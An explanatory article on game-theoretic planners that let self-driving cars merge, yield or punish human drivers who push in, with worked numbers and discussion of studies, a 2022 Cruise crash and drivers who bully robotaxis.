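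One remedy is to reduce the planner's confidence in its model of the human driver. Fisac and colleagues varied a confidence setting β, under which the probability of a human action is proportional to exp(β × its value to the human). If yielding is worth 2 units more to the human than holding their speed, the planner predicts that they will yield 88% of the time with β at 1, but only 65% with β at 0.3. In the overtaking test, the car overtook with β at 1 and stayed behind with β below 0.3. β therefore controls assertiveness, but using one value for every driver makes the car either too bold with distracted drivers or too timid with attentive ones. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes merging as a problem in which the car must also estimate each driver's willingness to yield.

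### A price for inconveniencing other people

A planner that maximises only its own car's reward has no reason to care if a merge makes somebody else brake, as long as the car gets through safely. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a price for this. Their planner works with costs instead of rewards, and the car minimises:

*C*(self) + λ × max(0, *C*(human) − *C*(alternative))

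*C*(self) is the car's own cost, and *C*(human) is the human's cost given the car's plan. *C*(alternative) is the lowest cost the human could have had in a comparison situation, and λ sets the weight given to courtesy. The car is penalized only when its plan raises the human's cost above *C*(alternative), and it gets no reward for lowering the human's cost below that level. Sun and colleagues base this on research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

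They tried three comparison situations:

- The self-driving car is not there.
- The car does everything it can to help the human.
- The car carries on as it was.

In simulated lane changes, a car with no courtesy term cut in closely and made the human brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep a steady speed. With the courtesy term, a car turning left across the human's path waited for them to pass instead of forcing them to brake.

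This makes merging safer when the human driver is distracted, because a driver who can keep their speed doesn't need to notice the car. At low values of λ, however, the car still relies on the human braking as its model predicts.

The choice of comparison situation can decide who goes first. In one simulation, the car was going straight while a human driver waited to turn right into its path. When the comparison was the car carrying on, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the car was not penalized for making them wait, and it went first. With either of the other comparisons, the human could have turned immediately, so the car braked to let them in. If the car is on a priority road, braking gives up its right of way, and drivers could learn to take advantage of this. Designers could avoid the problem by comparing the human's cost with what it would be if everyone followed the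 priority rules.

Sun and colleagues found that a courteous car merged behind the human driver instead of in front when the human's initial speed was high enough. A driver might therefore also be able to keep such a car from merging in front by speeding up as it prepares to merge.

To see whether people are courteous in this sense, Sun and colleagues used recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one model with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes, then tested both on the other 53. The courteous model planned paths closer to the ones people had driven, and left more room for the driver behind. Testing on new lane changes matters because adding a term usually improves a model's fit to its training data.

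Sun and colleagues leave open how courteous a car should be. They say that λ, the weight given to courtesy, is hard to choose, and that copying human drivers may not be the right goal. They also considered courtesy to only one person at a time. In one simulation with a high λ, the self-driving car backed up to block a car behind it so that the human could pass undisturbed.

### Safety limits on what the planner may choose

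Courtesy only adds a penalty to a plan's score, so a large enough benefit to the car can outweigh it. A safety filter removes dangerous plans before the software compares the rest. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner with such a filter, which the self-driving company Motional drove in dense city traffic. It generates a varied set of paths, discards those that fail the filter, and scores the others with a learned model. This planner doesn't use a leader-follower game, but one that does could also filter plans before scoring them. Sadigh also examines how errors in the learned human reward could make a plan unsafe, so that designers can check a planner against people who don't quite match its model.

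How much a filter restricts the car depends on how quickly and how hard it assumes the human driver will brake. Suppose the filter uses the RSS formula with the earlier motorway values, and both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s. The car may then merge only if the driver behind will have 90 metres of space, or 50 metres if the filter assumes that the driver will brake at 6 m/s² or more. Both distances already assume a response time of half a second, which is quick for a person. Dense traffic rarely has such gaps, so the car would again have to wait on the slip road. A filter that permits shorter gaps would let it merge, but would rely on the driver behind to react faster or brake harder.

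## Merging planners that estimate whether the other driver will yield

Sadigh's leader-follower planner uses the same model for every driver. Other merging planners track how each driver moves, estimate whether that driver will yield, and then go or wait.

Human drivers routinely estimate whether another driver will yield. Someone waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic looks for a driver who is slowing down to let them through. A self-driving car that can't read this signal has to wait until the road is clear.

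### Selfishness as an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much weight a person gives to somebody else's reward compared with their own, and expresses this as an angle φ (phi):

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

Suppose an oncoming driver could slow down to let a waiting car turn left. Slowing lowers the driver's reward by 1 unit and raises the waiting car's by 3. The driver then values slowing at 3 sin(φ) − cos(φ).

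| Type of driver | Angle | Value of slowing | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (wants to come out ahead of the other) | −45° | −2.83 | Carries on |
| Egoistic (cares only about their own reward) | 0° | −1 | Carries on |
| Prosocial (weights both rewards equally) | 45° | +1.41 | Slows down |
| Altruistic (cares only about the other's reward) | 90° | +3 | Slows down |

With these invented rewards, any driver with an angle above about 18° slows down. In psychologists' studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic, so a planner that treated everyone as egoistic would often wait unnecessarily.

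The software estimates a driver's angle from how they drive. For each of several candidate angles, it predicts the path a driver with that angle would take. It then compares the predictions with what the driver actually does and chooses the angle whose path fits best. If the oncoming car starts to brake, the prosocial prediction fits better than the egoistic one, and the self-driving car can plan to turn.

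Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101 in California. They measured the squared distance between predicted and actual positions and compared it with the same error from a model that ignored interaction between the drivers.

| Prediction model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.0 |
| Interaction, every driver egoistic | 0.947 |
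| Interaction, best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Interaction, angle estimated as the driver moves | 0.753 |

The full method reduced the error by about 25%. Because the measure squares distances, the typical miss shrank by about 13%. Much of the gain came from allowing drivers to care about each other at all. Updating the angle during the encounter lowered the error from 0.821 to 0.753.

Better predictions should help a car choose when to merge, but this test doesn't measure how much, because no self-driving car took part in the recorded merges. In the recordings, people's angles also depended on the situation. Merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane, so an estimate made while somebody is cruising may overstate how cooperative they will be once they want to change lanes.

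### How selfish the car itself should be

The same trade-off applies to the self-driving car's own goals. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, control it with a selfishness factor α (alpha). Their planner looks for the pair of plans, one for each vehicle, that maximises:

α × car's reward + (1 − α) × human's reward

The planner uses the human's plan as a prediction and recalculates after each step, as Sadigh's does. The factor α weights the car's reward against the human's, from 0 (only the human's reward counts) to 1 (only the car's counts). An α of 0.6 weights the two rewards in the same ratio as a social value orientation of about 34°.

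Twenty-one people used a keyboard to drive a simulated car that started beside the self-driving one. Each vehicle had to move into the other's lane within 100 or 200 metres. The researchers did not tell participants that software controlled the other car. Across 325 trials, the failure rate changed with α.

| Selfishness factor | Human failed to reach the lane | Self-driving car failed to reach the lane |
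|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The completely unselfish car did worst, even for the human it was supposed to help. Its score didn't depend on which lane it was in, so it kept switching between equally good plans and steered back and forth. Participants also rated it the least considerate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems to act rationally.

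The completely selfish car (α = 1) also did worse than the car with α = 0.6. Its planner predicts that the human will also work towards the car's goal, and it has to change its plan when they don't. Bansal and colleagues argue that Sadigh's planner would behave the same way in this task.

The differences among the middle and upper settings depend on a few trials. The 2.1% failure rate at 0.6 is about one failure in 47, compared with about four in 60 for the selfish car. Merging time gives firmer support, since people took significantly less time to merge at 0.6 than at 1 (p < 0.05). *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* also suggests that cars can benefit from being courteous, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, selfish cars improved mobility but reduced safety.

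Bansal and colleagues fixed α in advance for each trial. They propose estimating a suitable value during each encounter, which would bring the method closer to Schwarting's.

### One plan if the driver yields and another if not

An estimate of whether the other driver will yield can still be wrong, so a planner needs a way to act under uncertainty. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) describes a planner, GT-BMPC, that prepares for both possibilities.

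The software first lists the car's options, such as staying in its lane, merging ahead of or behind the nearest vehicle, or probing, which means moving partway towards the other lane to see how the other driver responds. The other driver can either assert or yield. The software simulates 5 seconds of traffic for each combination and scores the results for safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the lane. It then looks for equilibria, as in the game of chicken.

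The simulated drivers differ in how far away they perceive the merging car to be:

perceived distance = actual distance × β^(2 × sideways distance ÷ lane width)

Suppose the merging car is 10 metres ahead and half a lane to the side. A driver with β = 1.5 reacts as if it were 15 metres ahead, and a driver with β = 3 reacts as if it were 30 metres ahead. The second driver is therefore less likely to slow down. Once the car is fully in the lane, both react to the true distance.

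As the real driver moves, the software uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the chance that the driver will yield. Suppose the estimate starts at 50% and the driver slows in a way that is three times as likely if they are yielding as if they are not. The estimate then rises to 75%. A second such observation raises it to 90%, a third to 96% and a fourth to almost 99%.

The planner then makes two detailed plans with the same first step, one for a driver who yields and one for a driver who doesn't. The first step has to suit both cases, but each plan's later steps only have to suit its own. This lets the car begin to move over while keeping a way back, whereas a single plan that had to be safe in both cases would often force it to give up the merge. The shared step lasts only a tenth of a second, but the planner replans ten times a second, so the car keeps both options open for as long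 as both seem possible. The planner doesn't guarantee safety, because it penalizes collisions heavily instead of ruling them out.

Zhang and colleagues compared GT-BMPC with five other planners in 100 4-second merging scenarios taken from recorded traffic. In one version, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car did, while in the other they reacted to it.

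| Planner | Collisions when others didn't react | Collisions when others reacted |
|---|---|---|
| GT-BMPC | 0 | 0 |
| NE-MPC: a similar game, but one plan | 0 | 0 |
| SE-MPC: leader-follower game | 1 | 0 |
| Y-MPC: assumes that others yield | 1 | 0 |
| PGame: a game that tends to assume cooperation | 6 | 2 |
| iLQGame: plans one joint equilibrium for all vehicles | 5 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collisions of SE-MPC, Y-MPC and PGame to the assumption that other vehicles would cooperate, when those vehicles didn't. Vehicles that replay a recording are a reasonable stand-in for distracted drivers, though most real drivers would respond to a car moving in front of them. One collision in 100 scenarios is also weak evidence that one planner is more dangerous than another, since a planner with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

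NE-MPC used only one plan and still avoided every collision, so allowing for assertive drivers seems to have mattered more than branching. The second plan mainly increased the safety margin. In one scenario, a driver slowed for the first second and then sped up. All three planners tested there began to merge and then tried to cancel, but Y-MPC reacted too late and crashed. The shortest time to collision, assuming both vehicles kept their speed and heading, was 4.1 seconds with GT-BMPC and 2.5 seconds with NE-MPC.

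This extra margin had little effect on progress. When other vehicles didn't react, GT-BMPC finished an average of 1.21 metres from its position in the target lane, compared with 1.13 metres for the planner that assumed everyone would yield.

### An equilibrium planner on a test track

Planners like these must finish calculating before traffic changes. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to find an equilibrium. The software scores each pair of plans by adding up how much each driver could gain by changing only their own plan, so a score of zero means the pair is an equilibrium.

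In the earlier game of chicken, two drivers who both yield would each gain 2 by going instead, so that pair of choices scores 4. If one goes and the other yields, the score is zero. Naidja and colleagues exclude pairs of plans that break shared limits, such as pairs that would make the vehicles collide. The software samples many pairs and moves its search towards those with the lowest scores. With 160 possible plans for each vehicle, the software took less than 50 milliseconds.

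They tested it with an automated Renault Zoé and a human driver at an unsignalled crossroads on a closed French test track. The vehicles approached from opposite directions and both turned left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s, let the human clear the shared area and then crossed without stopping. In another, the human was still far away and the Zoé went first.

Both runs went smoothly, but neither involved much conflict between the vehicles, and two runs are too few to establish a collision rate. The method also handles only one other vehicle at a time. Because a contest over who goes first has more than one equilibrium, the software still has to predict which one the human driver has in mind.

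### How the other driver experiences the encounter

Researchers usually test interaction-aware planners on recorded or simulated drivers, who can't report whether the car confused or frightened them. For *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) put 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, two at a time. Each drove 40 merges, half against the other participant and half against a self-driving car. The researchers told participants they would meet only each other.

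The self-driving car used Sadigh's leader-follower planner, adapted to the simulator. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the self-driving car and about 1% of trials between people. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 14 collisions in total, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Other measures showed a clearer difference between the self-driving and human-driven cars. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the self-driving car, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as extra mental effort. They also reported feeling safe less often at the end of a merge with the self-driving car. The cars had different colours, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One wrote that the green car, which was self-driving, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the self-driving cars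 aggressive or reckless.

Of those 13, seven became more cautious around cars they found hard to predict, and five tried to get ahead of them. A car that changes its plan can therefore provoke the behaviour it is trying to predict. Estimating planners run this risk too, since they revise their plans whenever a driver does something unexpected. However, the simulator had no rear-view mirrors, which may have made every merge harder than on a road.

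### Acting aggressive to get the turn

A planner that responds to how people drive also gives them a reason to drive differently. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that recognises aggressive drivers, yields to them and keeps further away.

Their software watches a driver for 5 seconds and scores behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. It converts the score into a risk setting θ (theta), which is negative for drivers who seek risk and positive for those who avoid it. The planner predicts that a driver will try to minimise:

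(1/θ) × log(average of e^(θ × cost))

Suppose waiting always has a cost of 1, while pushing in has a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the average cost is the same. A driver with θ = 1 treats pushing in as if it cost 1.43 and waits, while a driver with θ = −1 treats it as if it cost 0.57 and pushes in.

Yielding to the second driver is sensible if the estimate is right. Chandra and colleagues point out that a planner treating every driver as neutral may get too close to an aggressive driver or end up in a brief deadlock with a cautious one. In their tests, assuming neutrality changed the smallest distance between the vehicles by at most about 4 centimetres, or 10%. People drove in one simulator and the software planned the merges in another, so no driver could respond to the planner or exploit it.

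On a road, drivers could bluff. The software can't distinguish a patient driver who speeds and weaves for 5 seconds from an aggressive one, so it gives both the same priority. The bluff doesn't have to be very convincing. With the payoffs in the earlier game of chicken, the car should go only if it is more than 98% sure that the other driver will yield. In the Bayes example, reaching that level takes four observations of slowing. One equally strong sign of speeding up would bring the estimate back to 96%, and the car should then wait.

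*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) uses an auction to decide the order in which drivers cross junctions without signals. Each driver's aggressiveness serves as their bid, so the most aggressive driver goes first. Chandra and Manocha argue that cautious drivers gain nothing by pretending to be aggressive, because going earlier carries a risk that serves as the payment in the auction.

Suppose driver A values time at 2 and driver B values it at 3. Whoever goes first finishes in 2 seconds, and the other finishes in 4. Each driver's reward is that value divided by their finishing time.

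- If A behaves honestly, B goes first and A gets 2/4 = 0.5.
- If A outbids B, A gets 2/2 = 1 but pays a price of 3 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.75, which leaves 0.25.

Bluffing therefore makes A worse off. The proof holds for an auction that collects the payment, such as the ones search engines use to sell advertisements, but nobody collects it at a junction. Chandra and Manocha assume that the danger of going first equals the payment, but a self-driving car that recognises aggression and yields removes most of that danger. Without the payment, A gets 1 by bluffing and 0.5 by being honest.

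Speeding and weaving can still cause a crash with somebody else or attract the police, so few people would do it to gain one place in a queue. Yielding to drivers who really are aggressive also prevents crashes. In Chandra and Manocha's simulations with 20% aggressive drivers, the collision rate was 0.33% when the most aggressive went first and 7.18% when drivers were supposed to go in order of arrival. But their model leaves out right-of-way rules, which are harder to cheat than a test of driving style because they depend on the cars' positions.

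A planner could make bluffing harder by considering whether the other driver can still stop, instead of how aggressively they have been driving. The car has to yield to a driver who can no longer stop, but not necessarily to one who is just going fast. Drivers could still force it to yield by speeding up until they couldn't stop, as in Schelling's example, but they would have to take a real risk. GT-BMPC's probing move could also expose a bluff, because a driver who is only pretending has to decide whether to keep going when the car edges towards the lane. The car must still be able to retreat at that point, since the driver may slow down and then speed up, as in Zhang's case study.

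Planners that estimate whether the other driver will yield are still harder to exploit than a car that always yields, because they can merge when a driver makes room. This advantage is smaller the more easily a driver can appear unwilling to yield.

### A wrong prediction in San Francisco

A wrong estimate can also injure people. On June 3, 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors, collided with another vehicle in San Francisco. Cruise reported the crash the next day to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, according to the agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that a Toyota hit the car at about 11 p.m. as it turned left across oncoming traffic, and that two people were injured. Cruise had received its permit to charge for driverless rides the day before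 the crash.

According to Gizmodo, the recall report attributes the stop to a safety feature called the "reflexive planner". The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, and the Cruise car braked hard partway through its own turn, but the oncoming car didn't follow the predicted path. Euronews (2022) reports Cruise's statement that its car had chosen the option with the least potential for a serious collision before the other driver suddenly changed direction. Cruise also said the police found the other driver most at fault, partly for driving at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone.

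The oncoming car's speed alone makes such a turn much harder to judge. A car 50 metres away arrives in 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, but in 2.8 seconds at 40 mph. The prediction about its direction also mattered, because it determined whether stopping was safe. A car that is unsure before a merge or a turn can usually wait, but once it is across another driver's lane, stopping may leave it in that driver's path. A branch planner would have had to compare braking and continuing, both for an oncoming car that turned and for one that went straight. By then, neither choice may have been safe in both cases.

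Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) covers all 80 driving systems with the software release in use at the time and estimates that all had the defect. According to the regulator's summary, reproduced in *Software may cause improper ads response* (2022), during such a left turn the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly or react too little when a road user suddenly changed path. Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making these turns and updated the software on July 6.

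Cruise later had to recall its software for the opposite error. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* states that unexpected braking could cause a driver following closely to hit the car from behind. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of California crashes involving self-driving cars in which human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of cases. A planner that brakes whenever it suspects another driver won't yield may be rear-ended while avoiding the vehicle ahead.

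## A planner that punishes drivers who push in

Merging planners treat each encounter separately, so a driver who forces the car to brake gets through, and the car treats them like anyone else the next time they meet. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, by Cooper, Littman and colleagues at Brown University, describes a planner that slows that driver down at their next encounter. The researchers tested it on people in an online game.

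### Why repeated meetings make cooperation enforceable

In a single game of chicken against a car that always brakes, a driver gets 0 for pushing in and −1 for waiting. Now suppose the two will meet again with probability *w*, and a car that had to back down will make that second meeting worse for the driver by *L* units. Pushing in then gains the driver 1 unit now and loses an average of *w* × *L* later. If *L* is 4, waiting is better for the driver whenever the chance of meeting again is above 25%.

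The general result is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone published it. If players meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting, and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. They stick to it because anyone who deviates can expect punishment. Following the right-of-way rule is one such outcome.

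Drivers also have to believe the threat. Punishing a driver can't undo what they did and delays the car further, so a planner that scored each trip separately would never do it. Programming the car to always punish is a commitment of the kind Schelling described, and it makes the threat believable as long as drivers know about it.

### Holding the driver to a set value

Unrestricted punishment could include deliberately crashing into the other car. Cooper and colleagues wanted a punishment that was severe enough to deter people but cost the self-driving car as little as possible. Their Stackelberg punishment is:

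the π that maximises *V*(car), provided that *V*(driver) ≤ θ

- π is the car's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation that could arise.
- *V*(car) and *V*(driver) are the average scores each gets when the driver makes the best response to that policy.
- θ is the cap on the driver's score.

Without the cap, this is the ordinary leader-follower solution, which some merging planners approximate.

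The software finds the policy by representing the game as a tree, in which each branching point is one player's turn and each end point gives both players' scores. It works backwards from the end points, listing the score pairs that the car could bring about from each branching point. On its turn, the car can choose any branch or pick between branches at random, which also makes the scores in between available. On the driver's turn, a score pair stays on the list only if the driver would choose the branch leading to it when the car threatens to make the other branches as bad as possible for the driver. At the start of the tree, the software picks the pair with the highest score for the car among those that respect the cap.

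In a made-up example, a driver either waits or goes, and the car then responds.

| Driver's choice | Car's response | Driver's score | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Crosses quickly | 10 | 12 |
| Waits | Crawls across | 2 | 4 |
| Goes | Backs off | 12 | 10 |
| Goes | Stands its ground | 2 | 2 |

With no cap, the car commits to standing its ground if the driver goes and crossing quickly if the driver waits. The driver waits, and the scores are 10 and 12. With a cap of 6, the car still commits to standing its ground if the driver goes, but crawls half the time when the driver waits. The driver still does better by waiting and gets an average of 6, while the car gets 8.

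### The one-lane bridge

In the online game, a human-controlled car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants started closer in half of their rounds. They earned $0.13 per round, minus $0.01 for every two seconds they took to reach the other side.

Cooper and colleagues computed the punishment on a simpler version with four positions for each car: at the start, before the bridge, on the bridge and finished. With ten turns for each player, even this version produced a tree with about 2.6 million branching and end points. They acknowledge that the method would need to be much more efficient to handle realistic driving. Allowing simultaneous moves or chance events makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

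They report that the car's behaviour changes with the value of θ.

| Value of θ | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Below $0.10 | Blocks: takes the bridge first and waits on it |
| $0.10 to just under $0.12 | Bullies: crosses first as quickly as possible, wherever it started |
| $0.12 or more | Yields: lets the driver cross first |

The last row doesn't follow from the definition. Bullying also keeps the driver under a $0.12 cap and scores higher for the car than yielding, so a car that maximised its own score would keep bullying. Cooper and colleagues note elsewhere that the car always bullies when there is no cap. The car would yield only if θ were the amount the driver had to receive, not just a maximum.

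In the experiment, θ was $0.02. The car blocks the driver for 18 seconds and then finishes crossing. A driver who takes 22 seconds earns $0.02, and after 26 seconds the round ends with no pay. Blocking the bridge indefinitely would be the harshest punishment in the game, but it would also hurt the car's own score.

The values in the table suggest that a driver earns about $0.12 by going first and $0.10 by waiting, so pushing in gains about two cents, or four seconds. The punishment costs the driver eight to ten cents in the next round. A driver who understands this should stop pushing in if the chance of another round is above about 25%, but the punishment doesn't deter a driver who knows that this round is the last.

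### Tit-for-tat and the horn

The car uses tit-for-tat, responding to what the driver did in the previous round. It normally follows the right-of-way rule. If the driver pushes in, the car backs off, then switches to punishing mode for the next round. It returns to normal once the driver respects the rule.

The car honks while a driver is bullying it and throughout any round in which it is punishing that driver. Cooper and colleagues added the horn because participants otherwise didn't understand why the car was behaving that way. A driver who finds the car blocking a bridge for no apparent reason may think its software is faulty and not connect the blocking with having pushed in.

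Tit-for-tat could go wrong between two cars that both use it. In punishing mode, a car takes the bridge even when the other vehicle is closer. A second car with the same software would classify that as bullying and punish it in the next round, so one misclassification could start a series of retaliations. Cooper and colleagues leave other response strategies to future work.

### What participants did

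Fifty-five people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each played 20 rounds. The 18 in the control group met a car that always backed off, while the other 37 met the punishing car. Cooper and colleagues counted a participant as bullying if the car had the right of way but the participant forced it off the bridge and finished first, or if the participant kept the car from finishing within 26 seconds.

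About 15% of participants never bullied the car. The analysis excludes them because both groups faced the same conditions until a participant's first offence.

| | Control group | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

All 16 controls pushed in again, compared with 17 of the 31 people who faced punishment (p = 0.0016). Most of those 17 stopped after a few more rounds. One participant wrote that pushing in had brought "a bit of extra cash", which they quickly lost in the next round. A control participant described the car as "completely submissive" and said they had acted in their own interest.

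In a survey afterwards, 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of those who met the punishing car (p < 0.005). The groups rated the car's behaviour similarly, with 91% and 85% calling it fair. But no whole number of people in a group of 18 or fewer rounds to 32%, so the survey percentages may come from slightly different groups.

The experiment didn't test the horn and the punishment separately. Some people might have stopped because the car honked, although their comments were mostly about the delay. Cooper and colleagues could have separated the two by having one group face a car that honked but never blocked the bridge.

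The result is good evidence that people who are paid to be quick will exploit a car that always backs off, and that many stop doing so when it costs them money. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real car, because nobody could get hurt, no traffic was waiting behind them, and the same car came back within seconds.

### Bystanders and angry drivers

On a road, the driver who pushed in may never see that car again, and an 18-second block also delays everyone else who wants to cross. If ten vehicles are waiting, people who did nothing wrong lose three minutes in total. One of those vehicles could be an ambulance. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes a Waymo that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting in Austin, Texas. That car wasn't punishing anybody, but a deliberate block could have the same consequences.

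Blocking a road on purpose may also be unlawful. The punishing car in the game sometimes takes the bridge when the human has the right of way, so it breaks the rule it is meant to enforce. Its passengers also lose time, mostly for the benefit of the fleet's later passengers.

Punishment could also make an encounter more dangerous. *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles* (Paschalidis and Chen, 2022) cites interviews in which aggressive drivers saw themselves as correcting others, or "teaching them a lesson". A punishing car does much the same. The paper also cites a study in which people reacted more aggressively to a self-driving car than to an ordinary car in the same situation. In a survey reported by AutoInformed, 11% of drivers admitted to violent acts such as bumping another car on purpose. Aggressive drivers also go faster and make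 more mistakes, according to *University of Warwick studies effects of road rage on autonomous vehicles* (Brook-Jones, 2023).

Away from a one-lane bridge, an angry driver may be able to overtake a car that crawls along to punish them. The Minnesota Department of Transportation commissioned research after anecdotal reports of aggressive following and overtaking near a slow automated shuttle, including at crosswalks. A car that deliberately crawls could provoke the same behaviour.

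A Google patent application describes the opposite approach. Vice reports that its software would detect drivers who speed or weave between lanes and then drive more safely around them, much as Chandra and colleagues' planner yields to aggressive drivers.

Signalling the car's next move more clearly might prevent some contests without punishment. In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* (2023), 24 people drove their own cars towards an apparently self-driving car at a narrow point in the road. Signals that the car was accelerating or slowing down affected whether the drivers took priority.

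### People who want to delay the car

A delay deters only people who want to get somewhere. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, use "griefing", a term from online gaming, for antagonistic behaviour towards self-driving cars. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the behaviour was playful. In five studies across three countries over four years, they sent out ordinary cars with fake sensors and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers, driven by a person hidden in a car-seat costume, and recorded ten instances of griefing.

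Paschalidis and Chen summarise these incidents as mostly pedestrians testing the car, along with verbal abuse and one driver who tested it. Moore and colleagues thought curiosity was an important motive and that some people might want to show dominance. A car that honks and blocks the road may reward people who are curious about how it will react.

A longer paper with the same title, *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), proposes design principles for dealing with griefing. Moore and colleagues call the principles speculative and offer them to stimulate discussion. They don't know how long griefing will take to subside on its own, and argue that designers should plan for it in the meantime.

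Some people attack the car because they object to it. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for about six minutes while three passengers sat inside. The car wouldn't move while he stood close by. He wanted to hold it there, so a policy of blocking him in return would have helped him.

### Remembering and reporting offenders

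A fleet could make up for the lack of repeat meetings by sharing a record of offenders, so that a driver who pushed in front of one car would face consequences from the next. *System and Method for Detecting Bullying of Autonomous Vehicles While Driving* (Lawrenson, Nolan and colleagues, 2019), a patent application assigned to Panasonic, describes part of such a system. The car compares its sensor data with stored patterns of bullying, such as tailgating or braking hard in front of the car. When it finds a match, it saves evidence and identifies the other vehicle.

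If that vehicle already has a record, the software chooses a countermeasure. It can do the same if the vehicle belongs to an organisation with a record, such as a taxi company. The self-driving car might change speed or lane, flash its lights, explain the situation to its passengers, or send a report to the police or an insurer.

Lawrenson and colleagues define bullying broadly enough to include mistakes by inexperienced drivers and faults in other vehicles. Even with a narrower definition, the software would flag many innocent drivers if real bullying is rare. Suppose one close cut-in in 100 is deliberate bullying and the software classifies 95% of all cut-ins correctly. It would flag about five innocent drivers for every guilty one. A number plate also identifies a vehicle and not its driver, so a fleet could punish someone else who drives the same car, such as the offender's spouse. And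 if a different car in the fleet blocks the offender three days later, the offender is unlikely to connect the delay with the original offence, even if the car honks.

Reporting offenders to the police avoids some of these problems, because a person can review the recording and nobody has to block the road. The fine could be small. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, saving four seconds is worth about three cents. If only one offence in 1,000 led to a fine, a $34 fine would cancel the gain, at least for drivers who knew the odds.

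Recording people doesn't seem to deter them from bullying self-driving cars if they face no consequences. In *Road-Raging Humans are Bullying Uber’s Self-Driving Cars*, Tangermann quotes Eric Meyhofer, who led Uber's self-driving unit, as saying that people bullied its cars even though they were on video. Cameras may still reassure passengers. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that when five people on e-bikes surrounded a rider's Waymo, he felt safer than he would have in an ordinary taxi, partly because the car was recording them.

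Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers automatic fines based on robotaxi recordings, but concludes that no Western city would take the political risk. Robotaxi companies also avoid punishing people, because a public backlash could lose them their permission to operate. The essay favours embarrassing offenders with a loud alarm, or with a remote operator who tells them over a loudspeaker to step away. Pelikan and Jung's *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction* notes that there has been little research on how self-driving vehicles should use horns. But an alarm works immediately and doesn't require the car to identify anyone, which matters most with pedestrians, who have no number plates.

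## Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Pedestrians are harder to identify than drivers, but they usually wait because they have much more to lose in a crash. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to work out what might happen if self-driving cars removed that danger.

### A crosswalk without the danger

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. He explains that pedestrians on most streets today give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

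Even a tiny risk that a driver won't stop can make it better for a pedestrian to wait. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit by going first and loses 1 million by being hit. If one driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, stepping out brings an average loss of 10 units for a gain of 1. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million.

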